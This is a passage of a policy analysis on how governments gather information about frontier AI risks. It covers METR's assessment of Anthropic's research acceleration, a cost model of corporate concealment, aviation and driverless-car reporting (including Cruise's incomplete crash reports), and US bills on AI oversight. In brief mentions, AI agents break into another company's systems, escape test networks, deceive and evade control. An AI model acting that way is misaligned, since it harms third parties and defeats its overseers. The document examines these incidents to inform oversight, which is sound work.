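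Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. An index that combines many test scores gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. In informal polls, employees had said AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated those answers as very loose evidence.

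A doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. In the public version of its August report, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but said the pace had not yet doubled. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of a speedup just below a factor of two and said this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa reports. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

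In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was defensible as a best estimate, but it left out the company's own doubts about whether it had crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 securities filing (November 2026) that it had met the threshold. It based that decision on what it expected from future models, as its policy allows, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

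The public can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to tell readers when a finding depended on something they couldn't see, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

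### What the company's report would not have told officials

An official who read only the public version of the August report would have learned that Anthropic's research had not doubled in speed, but not that the company considered a doubling plausible. The official would also have had too favorable a view of the company's monitoring.

The private version would have corrected both impressions for a careful reader. But an official would still have had to decide whether Anthropic's arguments supported its conclusions. METR's main contribution in October was to notice that the models' limited abilities supported the low estimate of risk much better than the safeguards did. It reached that view using only the data in the private report. A government could have done the same with the document and enough people who understood it. Outsiders don't know whether California received anything so detailed,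 because developers' summaries to the state are confidential.

Some of the November findings required more information than either version of the August report contained. The report stopped at July 15, while METR's data ran into October and included newer unreleased models. METR could also ask researchers how to interpret the data. One said that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried many more with AI's help.

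Officials can read METR's published conclusions, but publication doesn't give them the redacted evidence. Anthropic says it is withholding this evidence because rivals could use it. That is a good reason not to publish it, but a much weaker reason not to give it to an agency that would keep it confidential. Kolt and colleagues would treat details of development this way. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, although a committee could then publish what it received.

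Officials would also need enough staff to interpret the evidence. METR's November study of one question at one company took about 28 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at five developers would take about 550 person-weeks a year, or roughly a dozen full-time specialists. Studying biological weapons or cybersecurity would require additional staff time.

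## Does a mandate bring in better information than a request?

A developer has some control over what information reaches officials, even when the law requires it to report. It might hide a problem, describe it vaguely or never look for it. Governments can discourage this by punishing concealment.

### A developer that weighs only money

Suppose a developer discovers a serious problem with a model and decides whether to report it purely by what each choice would cost. If it hides the problem, there is some chance, p, that the concealment comes to light. It would then pay a fine, F, and suffer other losses, L, such as lawsuits and departing customers. If it reports the problem, it pays C, which covers staff time, bad publicity and any delay that officials impose. The developer reports when

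p × (F + L) > C

In a hypothetical example, reporting would cost a developer $20 million, and the fine for not reporting is $1 million, the most SB 53 allows for one violation. If discovery would cost the developer nothing else, it will never report, because even certain discovery would cost it only $1 million. If discovery would also cost it $200 million in lost business, it will report when the chance of discovery exceeds 20 ÷ 201, or about 10%. If a use restriction then cuts the cost of reporting to $2 million, a 1% chance of discovery is enough.

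| Invented situation | C | F | L | Developer reports if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate, no other losses | $20 million | $1 million | $0 | No value is high enough |
| Request, large other losses | $20 million | $0 | $200 million | 10% |
| Mandate, large other losses | $20 million | $1 million | $200 million | 9.95% |
| Mandate with a use restriction | $2 million | $1 million | $200 million | 1% |
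| Mandate, and officials can delay the model | $100 million | $1 million | $200 million | 50% |

Turning the request into a mandate with a $1 million fine hardly changes the developer's decision. The use restriction does far more to encourage candor, but it works only if concealment also risks losses beyond the fine. Without those losses, reporting would still cost the developer $2 million, while concealment would cost at most $1 million.

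If officials can delay the model, the developer hides the problem unless it thinks there is at least about a 50% chance of discovery. Using reports to restrict models therefore makes developers less candid, unless the chance of detection or the penalties also rise. Penalties might have to rise a great deal. A developer that sees a 5% chance of discovery and would lose $100 million by reporting will report only if the fine for hiding the problem is more than $1.8 billion.

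Real developers care about more than money. Anthropic, for example, told the State Department about its model's false visa applications a day before the SI Force demanded such reports. But goodwill is not always enough. Only two of the 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments had publicly shown that they shared information with the government.

The model also treats a developer as one person who has all the facts. In a large company, the engineers who know about a problem may never speak to the employee who writes the report. The model doesn't account for vague reports or tests that were never run, either. Nobody knows p exactly, so a developer that underestimates it will hide problems it would have been better off reporting.

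### How aviation gets pilots to report mistakes

In December 1974, a Trans World Airlines flight crashed in the mountains of northern Virginia, killing 92 people. The crash helped prompt the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, to ask people to report hazards before they caused accidents. Eisenbraun (1980) recounts in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that the FAA's own voluntary program, which opened in 1975, attracted few reports. Aviation groups believed that the agency had manipulated or left out data they had given it for an earlier study of near collisions, and most opposed the program.

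The FAA then asked NASA, which does not punish pilots, to act as an "honest broker". Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent their reports to NASA. As Eisenbraun describes the early system, NASA staff first checked for reports of crimes and accidents, which they passed to the Justice Department or to accident investigators with the reporter's name. For the other reports, an analyst could phone the reporter with questions before deleting anything that might identify the person. NASA mailed back the strip of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing.

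People who report get two protections. First, a regulation quoted in NASA (2016) bars the FAA from using their reports, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action, except where they concern accidents or crimes. Second, if the FAA learns about a violation in some other way, it offers a waiver of the penalty, on conditions that include reporting within 10 days and having no violation on record from the previous five years (NASA, 2021).

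If a pilot strays into the wrong airspace and reports it to NASA, the waiver protects them from a penalty in case a controller noticed. In the model, this protection outweighs the burden of reporting, so C is negative and the pilot should report even if the chance of discovery is tiny.

Some officials thought the original waiver was too generous. It covered everyone involved in an incident, even if only one of them had reported it. In 1979 Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, proposed ending this "blanket immunity" because the agency believed it hindered enforcement. The head of a pilots' association called the plan "a return to ignorance", and Bond softened it.

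The program produced useful warnings. One led a major airport to resurface a runway that became dangerously slick in the rain, and others led to corrections of outdated charts. An advisory committee judged in 1979 that the program had met its goals, although the FAA's answers to the committee were largely negative. The committee included representatives of the groups that the waiver protected, so its praise is not fully independent. Several things also changed at once when NASA took over, so the waiver's effect is hard to isolate. Still, the early failure suggests that people are reluctant to confess to an agency they don't trust, even when it promises to use the information for safety.

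### Accidents and near misses

Aviation also has a reporting mandate, which requires aircraft operators to report accidents and certain incidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* explains. Operators need no promise of immunity to make these reports, because accidents are hard to hide. NASA describes the mandatory and voluntary systems as complementary, with accidents reported to the FAA and NTSB and the warning signs that precede them reported to NASA.

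The NTSB has also extended its mandate to some near misses. Since March 2010, operators have had to report certain alerts from onboard equipment that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft. Because a machine issues the alert, the duty to report doesn't depend on a pilot's opinion of how close the other plane came. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, early signs were that NTSB investigations reduced risks quickly, though sometimes only in one place, while analysis of large data sets could take years to produce system-wide fixes.

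Officials can also lose reports they already have. After the government fired three quarters of its air traffic controllers during a 1981 strike, the FAA often cited a falling number of near-collision reports as evidence that flying was still safe, but near misses were in fact rising. A consumer group used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found that many had never reached the agency's database. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, reports that the FAA then raised its count from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984.

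Even the corrected counts measured danger poorly. Moore notes that pilots decided for themselves what was a near miss. He also notes that reports of near misses had gone up, although the 24 midair collisions in 1985 were the second-lowest total in 20 years. California's first summary of AI incidents will have a similar weakness, since developers make the first judgment about what counts as an incident.

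The principle of aviation's voluntary reporting system could be easier to apply to frontier AI than its design. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are thousands of others. The original database even left out the names of airlines and the make and model of aircraft, and the reports were still useful because many crews ran into the same hazards. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so if a report describes an AI agent that escaped from a test network, rivals may guess whose it was. Removing enough detail to prevent this might leave little useful information in the report.

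The protection also covers individuals, while most proposals for AI reporting cover companies. A second kind of aviation program is closer to what an AI developer might need. In these programs, an airline or other operator, the FAA and usually a labor union agree on how to handle employees' safety reports. FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 of them at 262 operators, for mechanics and dispatchers as well as pilots. An AI company could make a similar agreement with a government agency, so that an engineer who left a test network open could report it without losing their job. That would help with honest mistakes, but less with problems that senior managers wanted to hide.

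### The crash-reporting order for driverless cars

Driverless cars are a closer comparison because a few companies run complex AI systems and hold most of the data about what goes wrong. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, ordered named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The agency relied on a statute that lets it require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". Before the order, it had received few timely crash notices, and companies differed in what they sent.

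NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, took effect in June 2025 and is due to last until April 2028. It covers automated systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human watches the road. The company must report a crash on a public road within five days if someone died or went to a hospital, if an airbag opened, or if a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing. Most less serious crashes of automated vehicles go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

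A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it or during it, so a company must still report if its software handed control back to a human just before impact. The company must also report even if it hasn't verified the facts. A news story, customer complaint or lawsuit alleging a reportable crash is enough to start the time limit for reporting.

A company can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or untruthful reports, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA publishes most of what it receives. It cites the Supreme Court's food-stamp ruling and tells companies that it does not promise them privacy, but they may request confidential treatment for three items, including the written account of the crash.

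The 2025 amendment was meant to reduce paperwork. Companies used to file a first report within a day for serious crashes, then updates after 10 and 30 days even if they had nothing to add. They now have five days for the first report and update it only when they have new information. If two companies know the same facts about a crash, only one has to report it.

The legal duty to report crashes has not made the data complete. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that some cars automatically send detailed crash data to the manufacturer, while others send little or nothing. A manufacturer may not learn that its driver-assistance system was on unless the owner reports it. A company whose cars send more data can therefore appear to have more crashes. Companies have also confused driver-assistance systems with automated driving systems in their reports, and several reports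 may describe the same crash.

The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive, so comparing their crash counts can be misleading. Suppose one company has 40 crashes in 10 million miles and another has 10 crashes in 1 million. Someone who saw only the reports would think the first company's cars were more dangerous, even though their crash rate is less than half as high (4 per million miles against 10). Counts of AI incidents would need similar context, such as how many agents a developer runs and for how long.

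NHTSA uses the reports to decide which crashes to investigate, and it can require a recall if it finds a safety defect. In October 2023 it opened an investigation into how cars run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), behaved around pedestrians. The agency cited four incidents, two that Cruise had reported and two that had appeared only on social media. Within three weeks Cruise recalled the driving software in 950 cars. The order had helped NHTSA find the problem, but one of Cruise's reports had left out the most important fact.

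### The Cruise crash

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck her, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her. It stopped briefly, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to explain the car's behavior. Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024) contains both reports. Exponent found that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman. But the car's software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and it was programmed to pull over after those rather than make an emergency stop. Exponent concluded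 that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

Luu's notes on the investigation point out that the car's program allowed it to move as much as 100 feet. It stopped early because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

A Cruise engineer told colleagues about the second movement at 3:45 the next morning. By the time the company began briefing officials, more than 100 employees had received the information. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the crash and let it "speak for itself". In the meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. None of the Cruise staff mentioned the dragging. The city's police, fire and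 transport officials noticed the dragging and asked questions when the video played properly for them that afternoon.

### The incomplete reports

NHTSA's order required a description of events before, during and after a crash. Cruise assigned the one-day report to a paralegal, who later said he had not known about the dragging. He left it out, and the more senior staff who reviewed his draft did not discuss adding it. According to Luu's timeline, Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before it filed the report.

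For the 10-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for any news, including about the pedestrian's condition. One replied that there was none, referring only to her condition. The paralegal took this to mean there was no news at all and told NHTSA that there were "no updates". No lawyer appears to have checked the report before he filed it. The dragging first appeared in the 30-day report, after GM had pressed Cruise to include it. Even then, one Cruise lawyer argued that including it was unnecessary because the company would soon describe it in a recall notice.

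California officials had similar complaints. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. The California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees ride-hailing companies and driverless passenger services, received a full account only on October 19. Its December *Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC to Show Cause* (2023) required the company to explain why it should not face a penalty.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgment, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Bryant Walker Smith pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. In its report, the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not mention GM's, even though GM had prompted the correction.

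Prosecutors later obtained an admission that went further. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The admission was part of an agreement that let Cruise avoid a trial, so no jury weighed the evidence, but it is still a reason for caution about investigations that a company commissions into itself.

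### What the omission cost

The DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on October 24, 2023. Cruise paused its driverless service everywhere, and in December it announced it would cut 24% of its staff. Eleven employees involved in the briefings also left.

The fines came later and were much smaller. The Public Utilities Commission imposed its maximum fine of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024) reports that the commission also rejected calls for an independent investigation. In a settlement with NHTSA, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and accept at least two years of closer oversight. Under its agreement with prosecutors, Cruise also had to pay a $500,000 fine and set up a safety compliance program.

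These penalties total about $2.1 million. Cruise separately paid the injured woman $8 million, but that was compensation for the crash, not for anything the company had hidden. Losing the permit almost certainly hurt Cruise more than all the fines combined, though officials might have suspended it even if Cruise had described the crash fully. In the model's terms, L was far larger than F.

A company that weighed only money should have reported the dragging, because discovery was almost certain. Rescuers had freed the woman from under the car, more than 100 employees had received the information, and Cruise had given NHTSA the video. Cruise failed to report it mainly because its leaders were preoccupied with press stories that blamed their car for the first collision, and because they left the legally required report to someone who lacked the facts.

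Fear of consequences still seems to have mattered. When NHTSA said it planned to investigate, Cruise staff prepared to complain that such investigations were "punitive" and "reputationally harmful". Interviewees also recalled hearing that a colleague had felt relieved when the DMV didn't notice the dragging. The model predicts such attitudes when officials can act on a report.

The mandate helped even though NHTSA learned more from the video than from the compulsory reports. NHTSA had the authority to demand the video, and because Cruise had a duty to describe the whole crash, its omission was a violation that the agency could punish. Cruise then corrected four of its other crash reports. If NHTSA had only requested a report, Cruise could lawfully have described the collision and declined to say what happened next.

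### From crashes to frontier models

The crash-reporting order works best where its triggers are physical facts, such as whether an airbag opened. Under the state AI laws, by contrast, an intrusion that hurts nobody may be reportable only if the developer decides that its model's deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawmakers could choose more observable triggers, such as a model entering a computer system that its developer had no permission to use. They could also copy NHTSA's rule that an unverified allegation is enough to start the deadline.

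This would not settle every case. Cars are supposed to avoid all crashes, but AI developers deliberately provoke bad behavior in tests. A broad definition of a reportable incident could produce thousands of trivial reports, while a narrow one would miss new kinds of failure. Serious AI incidents are also much rarer than car crashes, so officials can't yet learn much from counting them. They would have to investigate each one closely, as the NTSB does with air accidents.

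The larger difference is in how easily incidents are detected. A crash on a public street leaves victims, witnesses and often video. When an AI agent gets around a safeguard inside a company, the only evidence may be in the company's own logs. Discovery is then much less likely, so a fine that would deter a carmaker may not deter an AI developer. The developer may not know about the incident either, as when Anthropic's first search of its records missed a break-in, and neither a penalty nor a promise of immunity can make a company report something it hasn't noticed.

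The case for a mandate with clear triggers is stronger for incidents that outsiders can see, such as an attack on another company. For mistakes that only insiders know about, aviation's experience favors a request with firm protection for those who answer it. Officials could use both, but they would need to decide which protection applies when a seemingly harmless mistake turns out to have hurt someone. Aviation excludes accidents from the protection.

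Developers may also need to learn new reporting habits. Luu argues that the conduct the Cruise investigation condemned is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large companies in it. If so, some AI developers will file incomplete reports at first without meaning to deceive anyone. Regulators would find those gaps only by comparing the reports with other evidence, as NHTSA did with the video.

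## What would the bills in Congress do with developers' reports?

NHTSA could act on what it learned about Cruise because Congress had given it power over unsafe cars. No federal agency has comparable power over frontier models. Three major proposals in Congress would create such a power, but none is law as of December 2026. They are the FRONTIER Act (which exists in two versions), the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act.

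Hashim and colleagues find that all three bills would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The main difference is that if officials do nothing, the developer may release its model under the FRONTIER Act but must keep waiting under the MONITOR Act.

### What developers would file under the July FRONTIER Act

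Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with two more sponsors from each party. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the sponsors took only seven weeks to turn the draft into a bill.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the states' compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but it sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. A start-up that spends billions and sells little is exempt from fines under the state laws, but the bill would count it as large once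 its three-year revenue passed $50 million.

| Document | Who provides it | How often | Who receives it | When the duty starts | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident report** | Any frontier developer | Within 72 hours of an incident | Commerce; states that opt in | When Commerce opens a reporting channel, due within 180 days | $1 million a day |
| **Summary of risks from in-house use** | Large developer | Every three months, or as agreed | Commerce; states that opt in | Same | $1 million a day |
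| **Transparency report** | Any frontier developer | At or before each release | The public; Commerce also gets an unredacted copy | At once | $1 million a day |
| **Registration statement** | Large developer | Every year | Commerce | After one year | $10,000 a day |
| **Compliance audit** | Auditor hired by a large developer | Every year | The public, Commerce, the US attorney general and states that opt in, all with redactions | After one year | $1 million a day |
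| **Safety assessment** | Licensed verifier hired by a very large developer | At least every six months | Commerce and the developer | Up to a year after Commerce licenses the first available verifier | $1 million a day |

At Commerce, a new official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would receive the reports.

The FRONTIER Act defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws do. Developers would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. In the earlier example, an agent enters another company's database and engineers stop it an hour later. The developer would probably not have to report this to the states if the agent hid nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to decide whether the incident was a loss of control, which the bill does not define. The developer could argue that it never lost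 control because its engineers stopped the intrusion, but an agent attacking another company's computers against instructions looks like a loss of control for at least that hour.

An incident report would have to include the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved in-house use. The Under Secretary could require more information by regulation and would have to review every report a developer files. Members of the public could file reports too.

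The section on reporting limits access to staff who need to know, but it doesn't restrict how the reports can be used. State attorneys general who opt in to receive the reports could also sue over violations. A report could therefore be used as evidence against the company that filed it.

The daily fine would give a developer more reason to report a problem. In the earlier example, a developer would lose $100 million by reporting and $200 million in business if caught hiding the problem. With a $1 million fine, it was better off hiding the problem unless the chance of discovery was at least about 50%. If the fine instead grows by $1 million a day and discovery comes after 90 days, the developer is better off reporting when that chance is above 100 ÷ (90 + 200), or about 34%. If discovery comes after a year, the threshold falls to about 18%. These figures assume that courts impose the maximum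 fine, which they may not.

### From a test result to an emergency order

Suppose a very large developer's testers find that an unreleased model can shut down a city's water supply on its own. The finding is not a critical safety incident, because it comes from a test and nothing has gone wrong. The next quarterly summary should cover it if the developer uses the model in-house. The transparency report must include the risk assessment and its results, but the developer can wait until release day to publish it.

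Officials are likely to hear sooner from the verifier, a private organization that the developer must hire and the Commerce Department must license. The verifier can ask for access to unredacted records, staff and systems whenever it needs it. If it decides that the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

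A verifier might be too lenient with a company that pays it, so the bill puts the verifier's license at risk. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if models the verifier has assessed turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

The standard for adequacy is less clear. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each, but nobody knows how to estimate the probability of a catastrophe with any confidence. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, for example, the verifier would have to weigh an expected toll of 100 deaths against benefits such as faster medical research.

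People could also dispute what counts as "imminent", which the bill defines as "present or impending". A dangerous model on an isolated computer might not meet that definition, but it probably would a week before its release.

The referral would allow, but not require, the Secretary to issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or in-house use. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. If the Secretary issued a provisional order on April 1 and a final one as it expired on May 16, the restriction would run until August 14 unless renewed. The Secretary would have to lift the restriction earlier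 if the developer met the order's conditions or the danger passed.

The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to the federal district court in Washington and on to the appeals court there. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful disobedience would be a crime.

Anthropic had far less protection in June 2026, when officials used export controls to restrict two of its models without publishing their reasons. The FRONTIER Act would also make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer issue a directive like the June one on those grounds, but they could still cite a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign government.

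### The argument over state laws

The proposal's treatment of state laws has changed twice since June. Obernolte and Trahan's original draft would have blocked a range of state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

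The July bill's narrower clause would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, presented the change as a response to criticism of the June draft. The sponsors' summary refers to "new" obligations but lists the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so a court might have to decide whether those three laws would remain in force.

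Losing them would matter less than it first seems, because the July bill would collect more than they do. It would cover theft of model weights even when it hurts nobody, apply its fines to smaller frontier developers and give federal officials the unredacted transparency reports. The bill could cause a larger problem later, because the Under Secretary could raise its thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less than 10^26 operations, Commerce could not extend the rules to those models, and states might not be allowed to regulate them either.

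Trahan has since released a revised FRONTIER Act that leaves stronger state laws in place. It is the least prescriptive of the three December proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. It still relies on independent verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models. Obernolte has not formally joined the bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

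### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 as part of a package on frontier AI, according to the news release carried by Targeted News Service. Independent organizations would evaluate advanced models, and a developer would need government approval before releasing one, which is a form of licensing.

If a model can attack a water supply, officials must find out and act before its release under the FRONTIER Act. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer must show that the model deserves approval. If the evidence is weak or missing, officials can withhold permission until they get something better, without having to prove that a catastrophe is imminent.

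An approval requirement would also be easier to challenge in court than the informal pressure of 2026, because courts can usually review a formal refusal.

Requiring approval before release does less to control models that a company never releases. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) praised the idea of putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks, and said legislation should require them at all AI companies. Such monitors could observe in-house use that a release license would not cover.

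It can be hard to tell from a bill's text whether developers would need approval or would only have to file information. Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, for example, would make developers submit information before deployment. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described it as barring a system from the market until it met the bill's safety criteria. Yet the purposes listed in the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) are to give Congress the data and insights it needs for oversight. These two descriptions would lead a developer to different conclusions about whether it could release a model after filing.

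### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

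This bill depends least on what developers choose to write down, because government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release and before in-house use. In the water-supply example, they might discover the problem, or at least be on site when the company's testers found it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

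The draft SAFE AI Act would also give CAISI, which now tests models under voluntary agreements, a power that no other proposal includes. CAISI could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing their models, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Reports on how a company uses AI to build its next model would then matter a great deal, because officials could limit the research itself.

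Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an agent broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the victim would have a clearer claim to compensation. In the earlier model of a developer's choice, this liability raises the cost of being caught. It also raises the cost of confessing, because the victim could learn from an incident report whom to sue.

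| | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who evaluates models** | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government staff inside companies |
| **How officials can stop a release** | Emergency order, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Power to block dangerous models | Withholding approval | Blocking order, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
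| **Binding federal safety standards for models** | No | No | A model needs approval | Yes |
| **Stronger state laws on frontier safety** | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Republican sponsors** | Three | None | None | One |

Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the emergency power would begin almost immediately. They are right that this is a long time in AI, but the July FRONTIER Act would not bring in its verifiers any sooner. Commerce would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year from the first suitable license to hire a verifier. Even if Commerce licensed a verifier on the day it finished the rules, developers could wait until about 18 months after the law passed to hire one, and the first assessment might take another six months. Incident reports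 under the FRONTIER Act could start sooner, within six months.

### Narrower bills and private drafts

Several other proposals would collect information without giving officials power over a model. A House bill introduced on June 25 would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Under such a rule, a developer would have to report the finding about the water supply. The 72-hour deadline in the July FRONTIER Act would not cover that finding because it applies only to incidents.

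The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors without human help. Rep. Whitesides's office describes it as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by more than 1,300 AI company employees asking the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The bill would help officials see how fast this development is moving, and the SAFE AI Act would let them limit it.

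A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, takes almost the opposite approach, concentrating on the power to act. Developers would need a way to shut their models down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lieu cites the Hugging Face attack and complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. Officials would still need to know how a model is behaving before they could use the shutdown power against it.

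Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a procedure similar to the FRONTIER Act's. Independent evaluators, whom the developers may pay, would examine a company and its models. Evaluators who found an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The draft uses California's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

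The differences favor developers. Evaluators would register with Commerce but would not need a license, so they would have less to lose by being lenient. The government would also have to persuade a court that a model is dangerous before blocking it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The model would therefore stay available while the judge decides. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary acts first and the developer goes to court afterwards.

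Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft bill might even make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic replied that the draft reflected policies it had advocated since June, but agreed to rewrite the part that would override some state laws, saying the wording was "not precise enough".

Senators have also worked on a broader bill. In September, negotiators wanted it to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much more drastic bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders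 unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). If superintelligence were banned, reports about it would serve mainly to catch people who break the ban.

### What would have to happen for a bill to pass

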